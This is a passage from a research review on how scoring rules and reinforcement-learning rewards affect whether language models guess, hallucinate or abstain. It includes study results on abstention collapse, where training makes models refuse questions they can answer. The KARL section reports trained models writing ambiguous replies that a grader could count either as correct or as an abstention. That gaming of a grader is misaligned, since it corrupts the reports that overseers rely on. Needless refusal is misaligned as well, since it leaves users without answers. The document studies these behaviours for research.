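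Reasoning can help a model recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning let a model correctly answer simple factual questions that it otherwise almost never got right. It proposes that the extra text gives the model room for more computation, whatever the words mean, and that writing down related facts can prompt the right one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also argues that thinking mainly helps models retrieve facts they have already stored.

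The kind of problem used in training also matters. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling the open model GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its recall by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of factual questions. The same instruction did not help on mathematics, where models already reason well by default. Reinforcement learning on factual questions improved the models' recall further. Part of the weakness in recall may therefore come from training on mathematics and code, and developers could correct it by rewarding factual answers too.

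### Longer thinking in the same model

Many reasoning models have a setting for how long they reason. Changing this setting doesn't change the trained model, so it tests the effect of longer reasoning but not of training.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long 14 models thought before answering without search. They told most of the models to answer only when sure. For most models, longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. On SimpleQA, the error rate rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 9 for GPT-5 and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B. For GPT-OSS-20B, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it thought for less time.

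The chains of thought suggest why. In one case, GPT-OSS-20B began with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details and became fairly sure of the date, which was wrong. But longer thinking can also make a model abstain more often. It cut Grok-3 mini's error rate on SimpleQA by 4.4 points, and 93% of the avoided errors became abstentions rather than correct answers.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what thinking can achieve. If a question has m equally likely answers and the model has information I about the right one, it fails to give the right answer with probability at least 1 − (I + log 2)/log m. For a birthday the model never saw, I is zero and m is 365, so it must fail at least 88% of the time however long it thinks. The bound counts abstentions as failures, so it limits accuracy but does not determine whether the model guesses.

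More reasoning can help when the model has a search tool. On a test of hard-to-find information, GPT-5 mini's accuracy with search rose from 41.2% to 53.0% as it reasoned longer, and its error rate fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, accuracy did not change and the error rate rose by more than 10 points.

Studies from 2026 find smaller effects on other kinds of question. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks answers against a defined reference world instead of general knowledge. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 4.8% both with reasoning off and at high effort, and 5.0% at low and medium effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without thinking to 8.1% at maximum effort. Most of that increase came from questions about causes, where its rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

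*PhantomBench* found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in others on questions about things that do not exist, but more thinking did not raise the rate. GPT-OSS-20B did better at medium effort than at low effort, the opposite of its pattern on SimpleQA. This may be because its longer chains of thought often ran past the length limit, so it gave no final answer that could contain a hallucination.

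The firmest conclusion, based on tests of the same models before and after training, is that rewarding only correct answers to mathematics problems makes small open models abstain less on unanswerable questions. It is less certain that this training raises the error rate on ordinary factual questions, because results vary with the training stages and the test. The wider claim that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models is still based largely on comparisons between products that differ in several ways. OpenAI could separate the causes for o3 by publishing results from before and after reinforcement learning, but its system card compares only finished models.

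## How can a test be scored so that guessing does not pay?

Accuracy tests and binary training rewards give both a wrong answer and "I don't know" a zero, so guessing can only raise the score. A test removes that incentive if it scores a wrong answer lower than an abstention. Many human exams already take marks off for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. They propose adding such penalties to the tests on which developers already compete, and telling the model what the penalty is.

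### From a reward to a penalty

A test can discourage guessing by awarding 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t points for abstaining, where t is between 0 and 1. A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by answering and t by abstaining, so it does better to answer only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, which is why Kalai and colleagues call t the correctness threshold.

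Exams usually express the same rule as a penalty for wrong answers. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives this version, in which a correct answer still earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −L. The error penalty L equals t/(1 − t), so t = L/(1 + L). Both versions rank models identically, because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number preserves the order of scores.

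| Error penalty L | Correctness threshold t | Average score for answering when 60% sure | Best choice when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Abstain |

When the penalty L for a wrong answer is 0, the score is plain accuracy. When L is 1, it is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, or net score. A very small penalty can be enough to stop blind guessing. A random guess at someone's birthday is right once in 365 times, so guessing lowers the expected score once L exceeds 1/364. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the threshold is 1/3. Larger penalties also discourage educated guesses.

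### Rescoring o4-mini and GPT-5 mini

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports SimpleQA results without search for o4-mini and its successor, GPT-5 mini (labeled gpt-5-thinking-mini). o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5 mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The table gives points per 100 questions.

| Error penalty | o4-mini | GPT-5 mini | A program that always abstains |
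|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| L = 1 | 24 − 75 = −51 | 22 − 26 = −4 | 0 |
| L = 3 | 24 − 225 = −201 | 22 − 78 = −56 | 0 |

The ranking flips at L = 2/49, or about 0.04, where 24 − 75L equals 22 − 26L. The matching threshold is about 4%, so o4-mini scores higher only for someone who would want an answer with a 4% chance of being right. The published percentages are rounded, so the exact point is uncertain. With the figures Kalai and colleagues got when they reran the two models in February 2026, the ranking flips at an L of about 0.08.

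Both models score below zero at L = 1, so a program that answered nothing would score higher. A model scores higher than that program only if the share of its attempted answers that are right exceeds t. GPT-5 mini got 46% of its attempts right and o4-mini 24%, so GPT-5 mini falls below zero once L passes about 0.85, and o4-mini once L passes about 0.32. Wei and colleagues made SimpleQA hard on purpose, so these scores do not mean that either model is worse than useless in general. A penalised score should be reported beside accuracy, because a program that never answers can look good on the penalised score alone.

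### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues call a test a closed rubric if the tester penalizes errors without telling the model. A model that is 60% sure should answer if the penalty L is 1 and abstain if L is 3, but the question doesn't show which penalty applies. A low score could then mean that the model misjudged its knowledge, or only that it assumed a different penalty. In an open rubric, the question explains how the tester will score errors and abstentions.

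For a threshold of 75%, their added text tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75% and explains that an abstention counts as 75% correct. For a threshold of zero, the text tells it never to abstain. They chose rewards for abstaining because they considered them easier to understand than penalties, and a small comparison suggested that models do about equally well with either.

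The open rubric also removes a disadvantage for cautious models. GPT-5 mini answers more SimpleQA questions correctly when told that abstaining earns nothing, and its accuracy rises above o4-mini's, at 21.8% to 20.2%. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students, who guess more in exams than in everyday life because they know how examiners award marks.

### The four-model experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026, they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

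The method was a consistency check in which a model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they agreed and "I don't know" if they didn't. Kalai and colleagues chose the check for its simplicity and note that other methods work better or are more efficient. The baseline was the average score of the same two answers without the check.

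They scored each model with and without the rule in the question. Each cell below gives the score without the check, then the score with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Score at L = 1, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
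| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy. GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Its error rate, which is its accuracy minus its score at L = 1, fell from 44% to 14%. The check therefore removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions, so it would raise GPT-5's score under any penalty per wrong answer above 7/30, or about 0.23. By the same arithmetic, the check would have raised all four models' scores under a penalty a little over 0.5.

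So the penalty favours the check even when the model isn't told about the penalty. Stating the penalty also raised scores without the check. At L = 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With both, GPT-5 reached 0.30.

Kalai and colleagues also report that, with a stated rule, the check helps at every penalty, including zero. At L = 0, however, abstaining is pointless, so they replaced the check with a prompt that asked the model to pick the better of its two answers. This prompt raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points. Because a developer could also use it on an ordinary accuracy test, the gain is weaker evidence for open rubrics than the results at L = 1.

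At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by always abstaining. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. A negative score at L = 3 means fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, although it was instructed to answer only when it was at least 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. The check improved the scores at these penalties too.

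The experiment used default settings, and Kalai and colleagues warn against treating it as a controlled comparison between models. It is also not certain which OpenAI model they tested, since the article names GPT-5 but a copy of the notes published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2. More importantly, the experiment covers one test and shows only that a better scoring rule would reward the check, not that developers would adopt that rule.

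### Do models follow a stated threshold?

An open rubric works as intended only if models act on the threshold it states. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on four families of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), each at three stages of post-training. The models answered 1,000 short factual questions with the wording Kalai and colleagues used. At t = 0.75, all twelve versions scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

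The models' abstention depended much more on the phrasing of the prompt than on the threshold t. On a subset of 500 questions, they abstained on 20% on average at t = 0.75. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points as t rose, when it should have increased. Two paraphrases of the same rule at t = 0.75 produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

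Moon also looked for inconsistent decisions, such as declining a question at a threshold of 50% but answering it at 90%. Across five thresholds, models made such reversals on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model did so on 40%. Moon cautions that these percentages aren't failure rates, because the stated threshold might change a model's confidence or the decisions might contain random noise.

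These failures could come from models not knowing how likely their answers are to be correct, so Moon ran a further test that gave them this probability. Each model saw its own earlier answer with the probability that it was correct, and chose whether to give the answer or abstain. If the probability was 80%, for example, a model that followed the rule would give the answer at t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Two of the four model families gave about as much weight to their own judgement of the answer as to the supplied probability, so the test only partly rules out poor self-knowledge as the cause. Still, many of these models seem unable to use the threshold even when they have the number to compare it with.

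Larger models did somewhat better. Among eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters, one scored well above zero at t = 0.75, but raising the threshold still changed abstention by less than 5 points in all eight. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, so Moon's results may apply mainly to small models. Other research that Moon reviews falls between these results. Kumaran and colleagues found that large models abstained more as the threshold rose but did not follow it exactly, with GPT-4o declining 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. *I-CALM* (2026), which also states payoffs in the prompt, found that rewarding abstention affected models far more than increasing the penalty for errors. These two changes are equivalent for a perfect test-taker, so this suggests that models respond to the wording as well as to the payoffs.

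Moon concludes that a high abstention rate under an open rubric is not evidence that a model follows the rubric. A tester should also report whether the model's decisions change with the threshold and which questions it chooses to answer.

A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model estimate whether its answer was true, corrected the estimates using questions with known answers, and released only the answers whose estimate exceeded t. This guarantees that raising t never produces more answers. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But the method can still score poorly. When Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse at t = 0.75 than abstaining on every question.

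### Who penalises errors

Some developers and testers now penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues attribute net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. Artificial Analysis does the same subtraction in AA-Omniscience. Both use a penalty of 1, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues consider that threshold wrong for some uses but arguably better than the threshold of zero that accuracy implies.

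OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports accuracy and error rate side by side. Readers can apply their own penalty for errors, as in the table above, but the card gives no single score that rewards abstention. Google still led with accuracy when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, and Kalai and colleagues cite its announcement as an example of developers using SimpleQA as an accuracy test. Wei and colleagues had intended a different use for SimpleQA, describing the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible and does not attempt those it is unsure of.

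Some tests reward caution without explicitly penalizing wrong answers. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, from a public collection of test code that the UK's AI Security Institute helped create, reports correct, wrong and unattempted answers separately, together with an F-score. The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right, which simplifies to 2 × correct ÷ (all questions + attempted questions). GPT-5 mini scores 0.30 and o4-mini 0.24. But the F-score still rewards some guessing, because one more guess raises it on average if the chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 0.30 gains from any guess with a better than 15% chance, and the threshold can never exceed 50%.

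Humanity's Last Exam, which gives no credit for abstaining, also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Kalai and colleagues argue that reporting this cannot replace a penalty for wrong answers. A model that invented a wrong answer to every question and stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score, while a model that was always right but always stated 0% confidence would have the worst possible score.

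Researchers who study abstention have adopted stated penalties more readily, as in Moon and *I-CALM*, but their tests do not determine which product leads a public leaderboard.

### Unstated thresholds, unequal harms and hedged answers

People who use chatbots rarely say how sure they need the answer to be. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are closer to real use in this respect, but they defend open rubrics as a test of whether a model can adjust its caution when told the stakes. A company could use that ability by stating a threshold in its own instructions to the model, so that users wouldn't need to. But if a frontier model's caution depended on phrasing as much as that of Moon's small models did, a good score under one wording would be weak evidence of how the model behaves under another.

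Some errors also do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym with a false statement about how many people an elevator can carry. A single penalty for a whole test will therefore suit some questions badly. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it sets no numbers. Scoring at several penalties, as Kalai and colleagues did, avoids choosing one. They also suggest that closed-rubric tests could attach a different penalty to each question, to find out whether a model can judge how much an error matters. They admit that putting numbers on different harms would be hard.

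Hedged answers are hard to score under any rule with only three outcomes. Suppose a model is asked the colour of an object in a room and replies "Most likely red". The grading instructions for the household robot test in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) list this exact reply as an answer, not an abstention. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues told their grader to count expressions of high uncertainty as abstention. If the object is blue and L is 3, the reply might lose 3 points under the first set of instructions and none under the second.

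The measured abstention rate can depend heavily on how abstentions are detected. In Moon's results, 12.7% of replies to the original wording declared an abstention in the first sentence, and a grading model recognised another 7.7% as abstentions only from the rest of the text. A simple program that looked for declared abstentions found almost none in three of the four model families. Telling the model to reply only with an answer or a fixed phrase would make grading easy, but that instruction raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Kalai and colleagues concede that their three categories are deliberately simple and that tests should eventually handle replies such as "I would guess".

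### Users who want an answer

A model that does well under a high penalty may decline to answer so often that people stop using it. *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an AI tool for policy and development research, describes a user who did not want "no answer" to be an option. He said that if AVA kept replying that it didn't know, "I'm just going to go and use Google". If many people feel the same way, a developer that adopts penalised scoring could lose users to one that doesn't.

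Most participants took the opposite view, at least for high-stakes work such as drafting policy, where they preferred an explicit "I do not know" to speculation. Some treated that answer as a prompt to rephrase the question. Another participant suggested that the tool should direct the user to somewhere that might have the answer, as a helpful person would. The participants were using a specialist tool for professional work, so someone asking a general chatbot about a film may be less patient.

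Abstention rates on tests also overstate how often users would get no answer. GPT-5 mini declined about half of SimpleQA's questions, but those are deliberately hard, and a model that can search the web has less reason to decline.

The scoring rule can also account for users' impatience. If an unanswered question annoys a user as much as losing k points, abstaining earns −k instead of 0, and answering has the higher expected score when p exceeds (L − k)/(1 + L). With L = 1 and k = 0.5, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%. Impatience is therefore a reason to lower the threshold, but it justifies the zero threshold of accuracy scoring only if declining annoys users as much as a wrong answer does. That is unlikely for someone who acts on the wrong answer.

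## What happens when training rewards “I don't know”?

Penalizing wrong answers changes which model scores highest on a test, but it does not make any model more cautious. To train for caution, a developer can use the same scoring rule as the reward in reinforcement learning. Unlike a binary reward, a ternary reward has a separate value for abstaining. It typically gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the scoring rule with an error penalty of L = 1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) credits Godin and colleagues with proposing a ternary reward for question answering in 2019.

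### How the third value changes the comparison

GRPO scores each attempt at a question against the average reward of its group. Suppose a model makes two attempts, one "I don't know" and one wrong answer. Under a binary reward, both get the same reward, so both have an advantage of 0 and the update cannot favour abstaining over answering wrongly. Under the ternary reward, they get 0 and −1. The average is −0.5, so the abstention is 0.5 above it and the wrong answer 0.5 below. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5, giving advantages of +1 and −1. The update makes abstaining more likely and the wrong answer less likely.

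The same thing happens in larger groups. In a group with one correct answer, three wrong answers and four abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of about −0.4 under the binary reward. Under the ternary reward, the group's average reward is −0.25, and the advantages are about +1.9 for the correct answer, +0.4 for each abstention and −1.1 for each wrong answer.

An abstention earns 0, which is above the average reward whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. If four attempts are correct, one is wrong and three are abstentions, the average is +0.375, so the update makes abstaining less likely. In principle, this reward trains a model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right.

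### The TruthRL experiment

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) describes the first full experiment with this reward on modern language models. (This is a different team from the Wei and colleagues who built SimpleQA.) The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages to consult. They then tested the models on CRAG and on three sets not used in training, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require a model to combine several facts. In every prompt, the researchers told the model to reason step by step and to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. They used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, to grade the answers.

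They compared the ternary reward with the untrained model, the same training under a binary reward, and several older methods. One of these, R-Tuning, samples 256 answers to each training question, replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" if none is right, then fine-tunes the model on the resulting data. The table gives averages over the four tests, without retrieved documents, as percentages of all questions. The abstention column is 100% minus the correct and wrong percentages.

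| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ternary reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binary reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
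| Qwen2.5-7B | Ternary reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

The binary reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention, much as Song and colleagues had found with mathematics problems. With the ternary reward, Llama gave about 33 fewer wrong answers and one fewer correct answer per 100 questions, and Qwen gave about 49 fewer wrong answers and four fewer correct ones. Both models still got about 40% of their attempted answers wrong. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, both gave more wrong answers than correct ones, so always abstaining would have given them a higher net score.

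The results were better with retrieved documents. Llama's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.4%, and its error rate fell from 54.1% to 18.8%. Qwen's accuracy fell by one point, and its error rate fell from 46.5% to 14.6%.

A model could get such results by abstaining more often on all questions, so Wei and colleagues also tested the Llama model on school mathematics. It abstained on only 2.7% of the problems, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. The version trained with R-Tuning abstained on 91.3%. On questions that offer two candidate answers, such as which of two things is larger, ternary training cut the error rate from 39.8% to 16.5%, and the model abstained on 14.6%. These results suggest that the model learned something about when to abstain.

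They also tried other rewards for abstaining. On CRAG with documents, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 led to abstention rates of 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7%. They concluded that 0 is best because it gave the highest net score. But net score also gives abstentions 0 points, so it favours a model trained with that reward. If an abstention earned half a point on the test, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would win by 51.6 to 49.2.

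The grader mattered at least as much as the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the grading model with a simple rule-based program, the trained model answered 3.6% of the questions, all incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. The program probably rejects many correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, so answering rarely earns a reward and the model learns to abstain.

### How a model learns to abstain on everything

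This failure is called abstention collapse, and it can also happen with a good grader. It develops in four steps:

1. The model is often wrong. If it answers correctly with probability p, the ternary reward pays p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. At p = 0.3 that is −0.4, while abstaining pays 0. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use this calculation to show that the reward sets a fixed threshold of 50%.
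2. On hard questions, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In every such group the abstentions have a positive advantage, so training on these questions pushes the model towards abstaining.
3. The same network handles all questions, so the model also begins to abstain on questions it could have answered.
4. Eventually all attempts in a group abstain. They earn equal rewards, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. It no longer produces the correct answers that could have drawn it back.

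In a pilot study for *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, before any training, on two sets of trivia-style questions. Among the groups of eight that could affect abstention, those with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common. They then trained Llama on NaturalQuestions. Under a binary reward, abstention fell to zero early and accuracy rose steadily. Under the ternary reward, abstention rose sharply while accuracy fell, which they call the abstention trap.

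The severity depended on how many examples went into each update. Gao and colleagues tried batches of 64, 128 and 256 and saw an early drop in accuracy with all three. With batches of 64, the model was quickly abstaining on every question and stopped learning.

### Why easy questions go silent too

If a model could decide separately for each question, the ternary reward would teach it to abstain on the hard ones and keep answering the easy ones. Developers usually add an anchor, a term that penalises the model for drifting from its starting behaviour, which should stop it from abstaining on everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (August 2026) that neither safeguard works under some conditions.

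Let s be the probability that the model answers a question, and v the internal number that sets s, so that a lower v means less answering. In their analysis, training moves v with a force of

s(1 − s) × [(1 + L)p − L − β(v − v₀)]

The terms (1 + L)p − L are the average score for answering, which is 2p − 1 when L is 1. The last term is the anchor's pull towards the starting value v₀, with strength β. Everything is multiplied by s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. So as the model's answering rate approaches zero, the effect of rewarding correct answers and the pull of the anchor both shrink towards zero.

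The collapse requires three conditions, and in the models that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of them prevents it:

- Answering every training question would lose points on average, which for L = 1 means that the model is right less than half the time.
- The questions share a limited internal signal for deciding whether to answer, so that pressure from the hard ones reaches the easy ones.
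- Abstaining is a separate action that the model takes instead of answering.

Under these conditions, the average loss per question shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so a loss of 0.04 points becomes about 0.004 after ten times as much training. A developer would see the training reward rise smoothly towards zero and might mistake this for progress, although the model is only answering less and less often. The model may eventually start answering again, but the theory predicts that this can take extremely long.

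GRPO adds another problem when the penalty L for a wrong answer is larger than 1. Suppose seven of the eight attempts in a group abstain and one is wrong. With L = 9 the wrong answer gets a reward of −9, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its advantage is about −2.6. With L = 1 it is also about −2.6, and a lone correct answer gets about +2.6 in both cases. Once answers become rare, the size of the penalty therefore has no effect, and the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, instead of the 90% that L = 9 was meant to require.

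Che and colleagues tested the collapse by training Qwen2.5-1.5B three times on a mixture of easy and hard questions. Within ten updates, the model's median probability of answering 500 other questions that it had answered well fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000, so that signal had caused the collapse.

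A 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten updates. It answered almost no questions for about 6,000 more updates, then partly recovered between updates 6,300 and 7,900. The researchers ran this version only once.

The conditions in these tests favoured a collapse. The researchers built the mixture so that answering would lose points, and the model's first word determined whether it answered or refused. The full-model runs also used a simpler relative of GRPO. The predictions about GRPO's penalty hold in exact calculations and in tests that trained only a small add-on to a frozen model.

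### Which models fell silent

The first condition can be compared with the other experiments, which used real question sets. Jha and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Granite-3.3 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The table compares their results with those from TruthRL and from Gao and colleagues' rerun of the ternary reward. In every row, the training reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The cells give percentages of test questions before and after training.

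| Source | Model and questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, NaturalQuestions | 23.0 → 11.9 | 44.5 → 5.1 | 32.5 → 83.0 |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, NaturalQuestions | 38.7 → 34.9 | 55.3 → 11.5 | 6.0 → 53.6 |
| Jha and colleagues | Granite-3.3-2B, medical exams | 44.8 → 15.0 | 48.6 → 6.0 | 6.6 → 78.0 |
| Jha and colleagues | Qwen-3-4B, medical exams | 65.4 → 55.7 | 27.3 → 27.0 | 7.3 → 16.0 |
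| Wei and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with documents | 48.8 → 56.6 | 43.5 → 19.4 | 7.7 → 24.0 |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG with documents | 49.0 → 50.4 | 38.4 → 17.3 | 12.6 → 32.3 |

The three models that began with more wrong answers than correct ones ended up abstaining on 54–83% of the questions, compared with 16–32% for the three that began with more correct answers. Some of this difference is intended, since a model should abstain more on a harder set. But Granite lost two thirds of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-7B lost half on NaturalQuestions, which is much more than caution requires.

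This pattern fits Che and colleagues' explanation of TruthRL's success. They suggest that answering earned a positive reward on average in its training data, perhaps because the model had documents to read, though they did not measure this. TruthRL also used L = 1, so GRPO could not distort the penalty. But the comparison is loose because the studies differ in questions, prompts and training, and Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions.

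They also found that small models are sensitive to the reward for abstaining. When they raised it from 0 to 0.3, Granite abstained on every question and Qwen-3-4B on 41%. With a reward of −0.25, both abstained on about 7%, as they had before training.

The opposite failure occurs when a model almost never abstains before training. On open-ended mathematics problems, the untrained Granite model said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time, so the training had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model abstained on none. Jha and colleagues got it to abstain by first fine-tuning it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, it abstained on 39% of the problems, and its accuracy fell from 46% to 35%.

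### Matching the reward to the question

Three teams proposed fixes in 2026. Each fix makes the incentive to abstain depend on how likely the model is to answer correctly, but the teams estimate this likelihood in different ways.

KARL bases its rewards on the model's current attempts at each question. If at least one of eight attempts is correct, a correct answer earns 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is correct, abstaining earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. This rule would still push the model towards abstaining on hard questions if it were used from the start, so Gao and colleagues split training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward, under which a question has no effect on training if none of the eight attempts is correct. The second stage applies the new rule to all questions and turns the remaining errors into abstentions.

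On NaturalQuestions, KARL produced more correct answers than the plain ternary reward, but also more errors. Llama-3.1-8B trained with KARL answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% wrongly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the ternary reward. Qwen2.5-7B answered 26.3% correctly and 24.2% wrongly with KARL, compared with 11.9% and 5.1%. The researchers judge this trade-off by a reliability score from earlier work by Xu and colleagues, on which KARL scores clearly higher for both models. By net score (correct minus wrong), KARL is higher for Llama, 26.0 to 23.4, but lower for Qwen, 2.1 to 6.8.

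The rule probably causes the extra errors. A model that is right only 20% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in 83% of groups of eight attempts. In those groups, a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, so the model again has a reason to guess.

The first stage also has to preserve some abstention. When Gao and colleagues used only binary rewards there, the model stopped abstaining altogether, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. They also found that when a single grading model sorted replies into correct, wrong and abstaining, the trained model learned to write ambiguous replies that could pass as correct or as an abstention. To prevent this, they first searched for phrases such as "I don't know" and sent only the remaining replies to the grading model.

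TIAR keeps the ternary reward but adjusts the advantages that GRPO computes from it. Pan and colleagues add 1 − 2p̂ to each abstention's advantage, where p̂ is the share of a group's attempted answers that are correct. In the group with one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, p̂ is 0.25, so each abstention's advantage rises by 0.5, from about 0.4 to 0.9. When more than half of the attempted answers are correct, the adjustment lowers the advantage of abstaining.

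They had first tried changing the reward itself. That raised the group's average reward on hard questions, which weakened the signal for the rare correct answers. Accuracy fell by 0.76 points. Adjusting the advantages afterwards avoids this.

TIAR's measured benefit is small. On AbstentionBench, it beat the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions by F1, a measure that combines how often a model abstains when it should with how often its abstentions are justified. If each method were equally likely to win each set, TIAR would win at least 17 about 36% of the time. Average accuracy was 72.6% against 72.7%. According to the paper's abstract, TIAR had the best F1 in five of six categories, but the results section lists only one such category for Llama-3.1-8B and two for Qwen3-8B. Each result comes from a single training run of 20 updates. TIAR is also unlikely to fix collapse, because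 it strengthens the push towards abstaining when a group has no correct answers.

AWA-RL is a training method for models that search before they answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) first trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B without a reward for refusing and used it to estimate p, the probability of a correct answer, for each training question. In the main training, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal 1 − p^γ. The value of γ, which they call courage, lies between 0 and 1, and lowering it reduces the reward for refusing. With γ = 1, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when p is above 50%. With γ = 0.2, the threshold is about 25%. The reward for refusing falls if the model refuses more often than these estimates predict and rises if it refuses less often.

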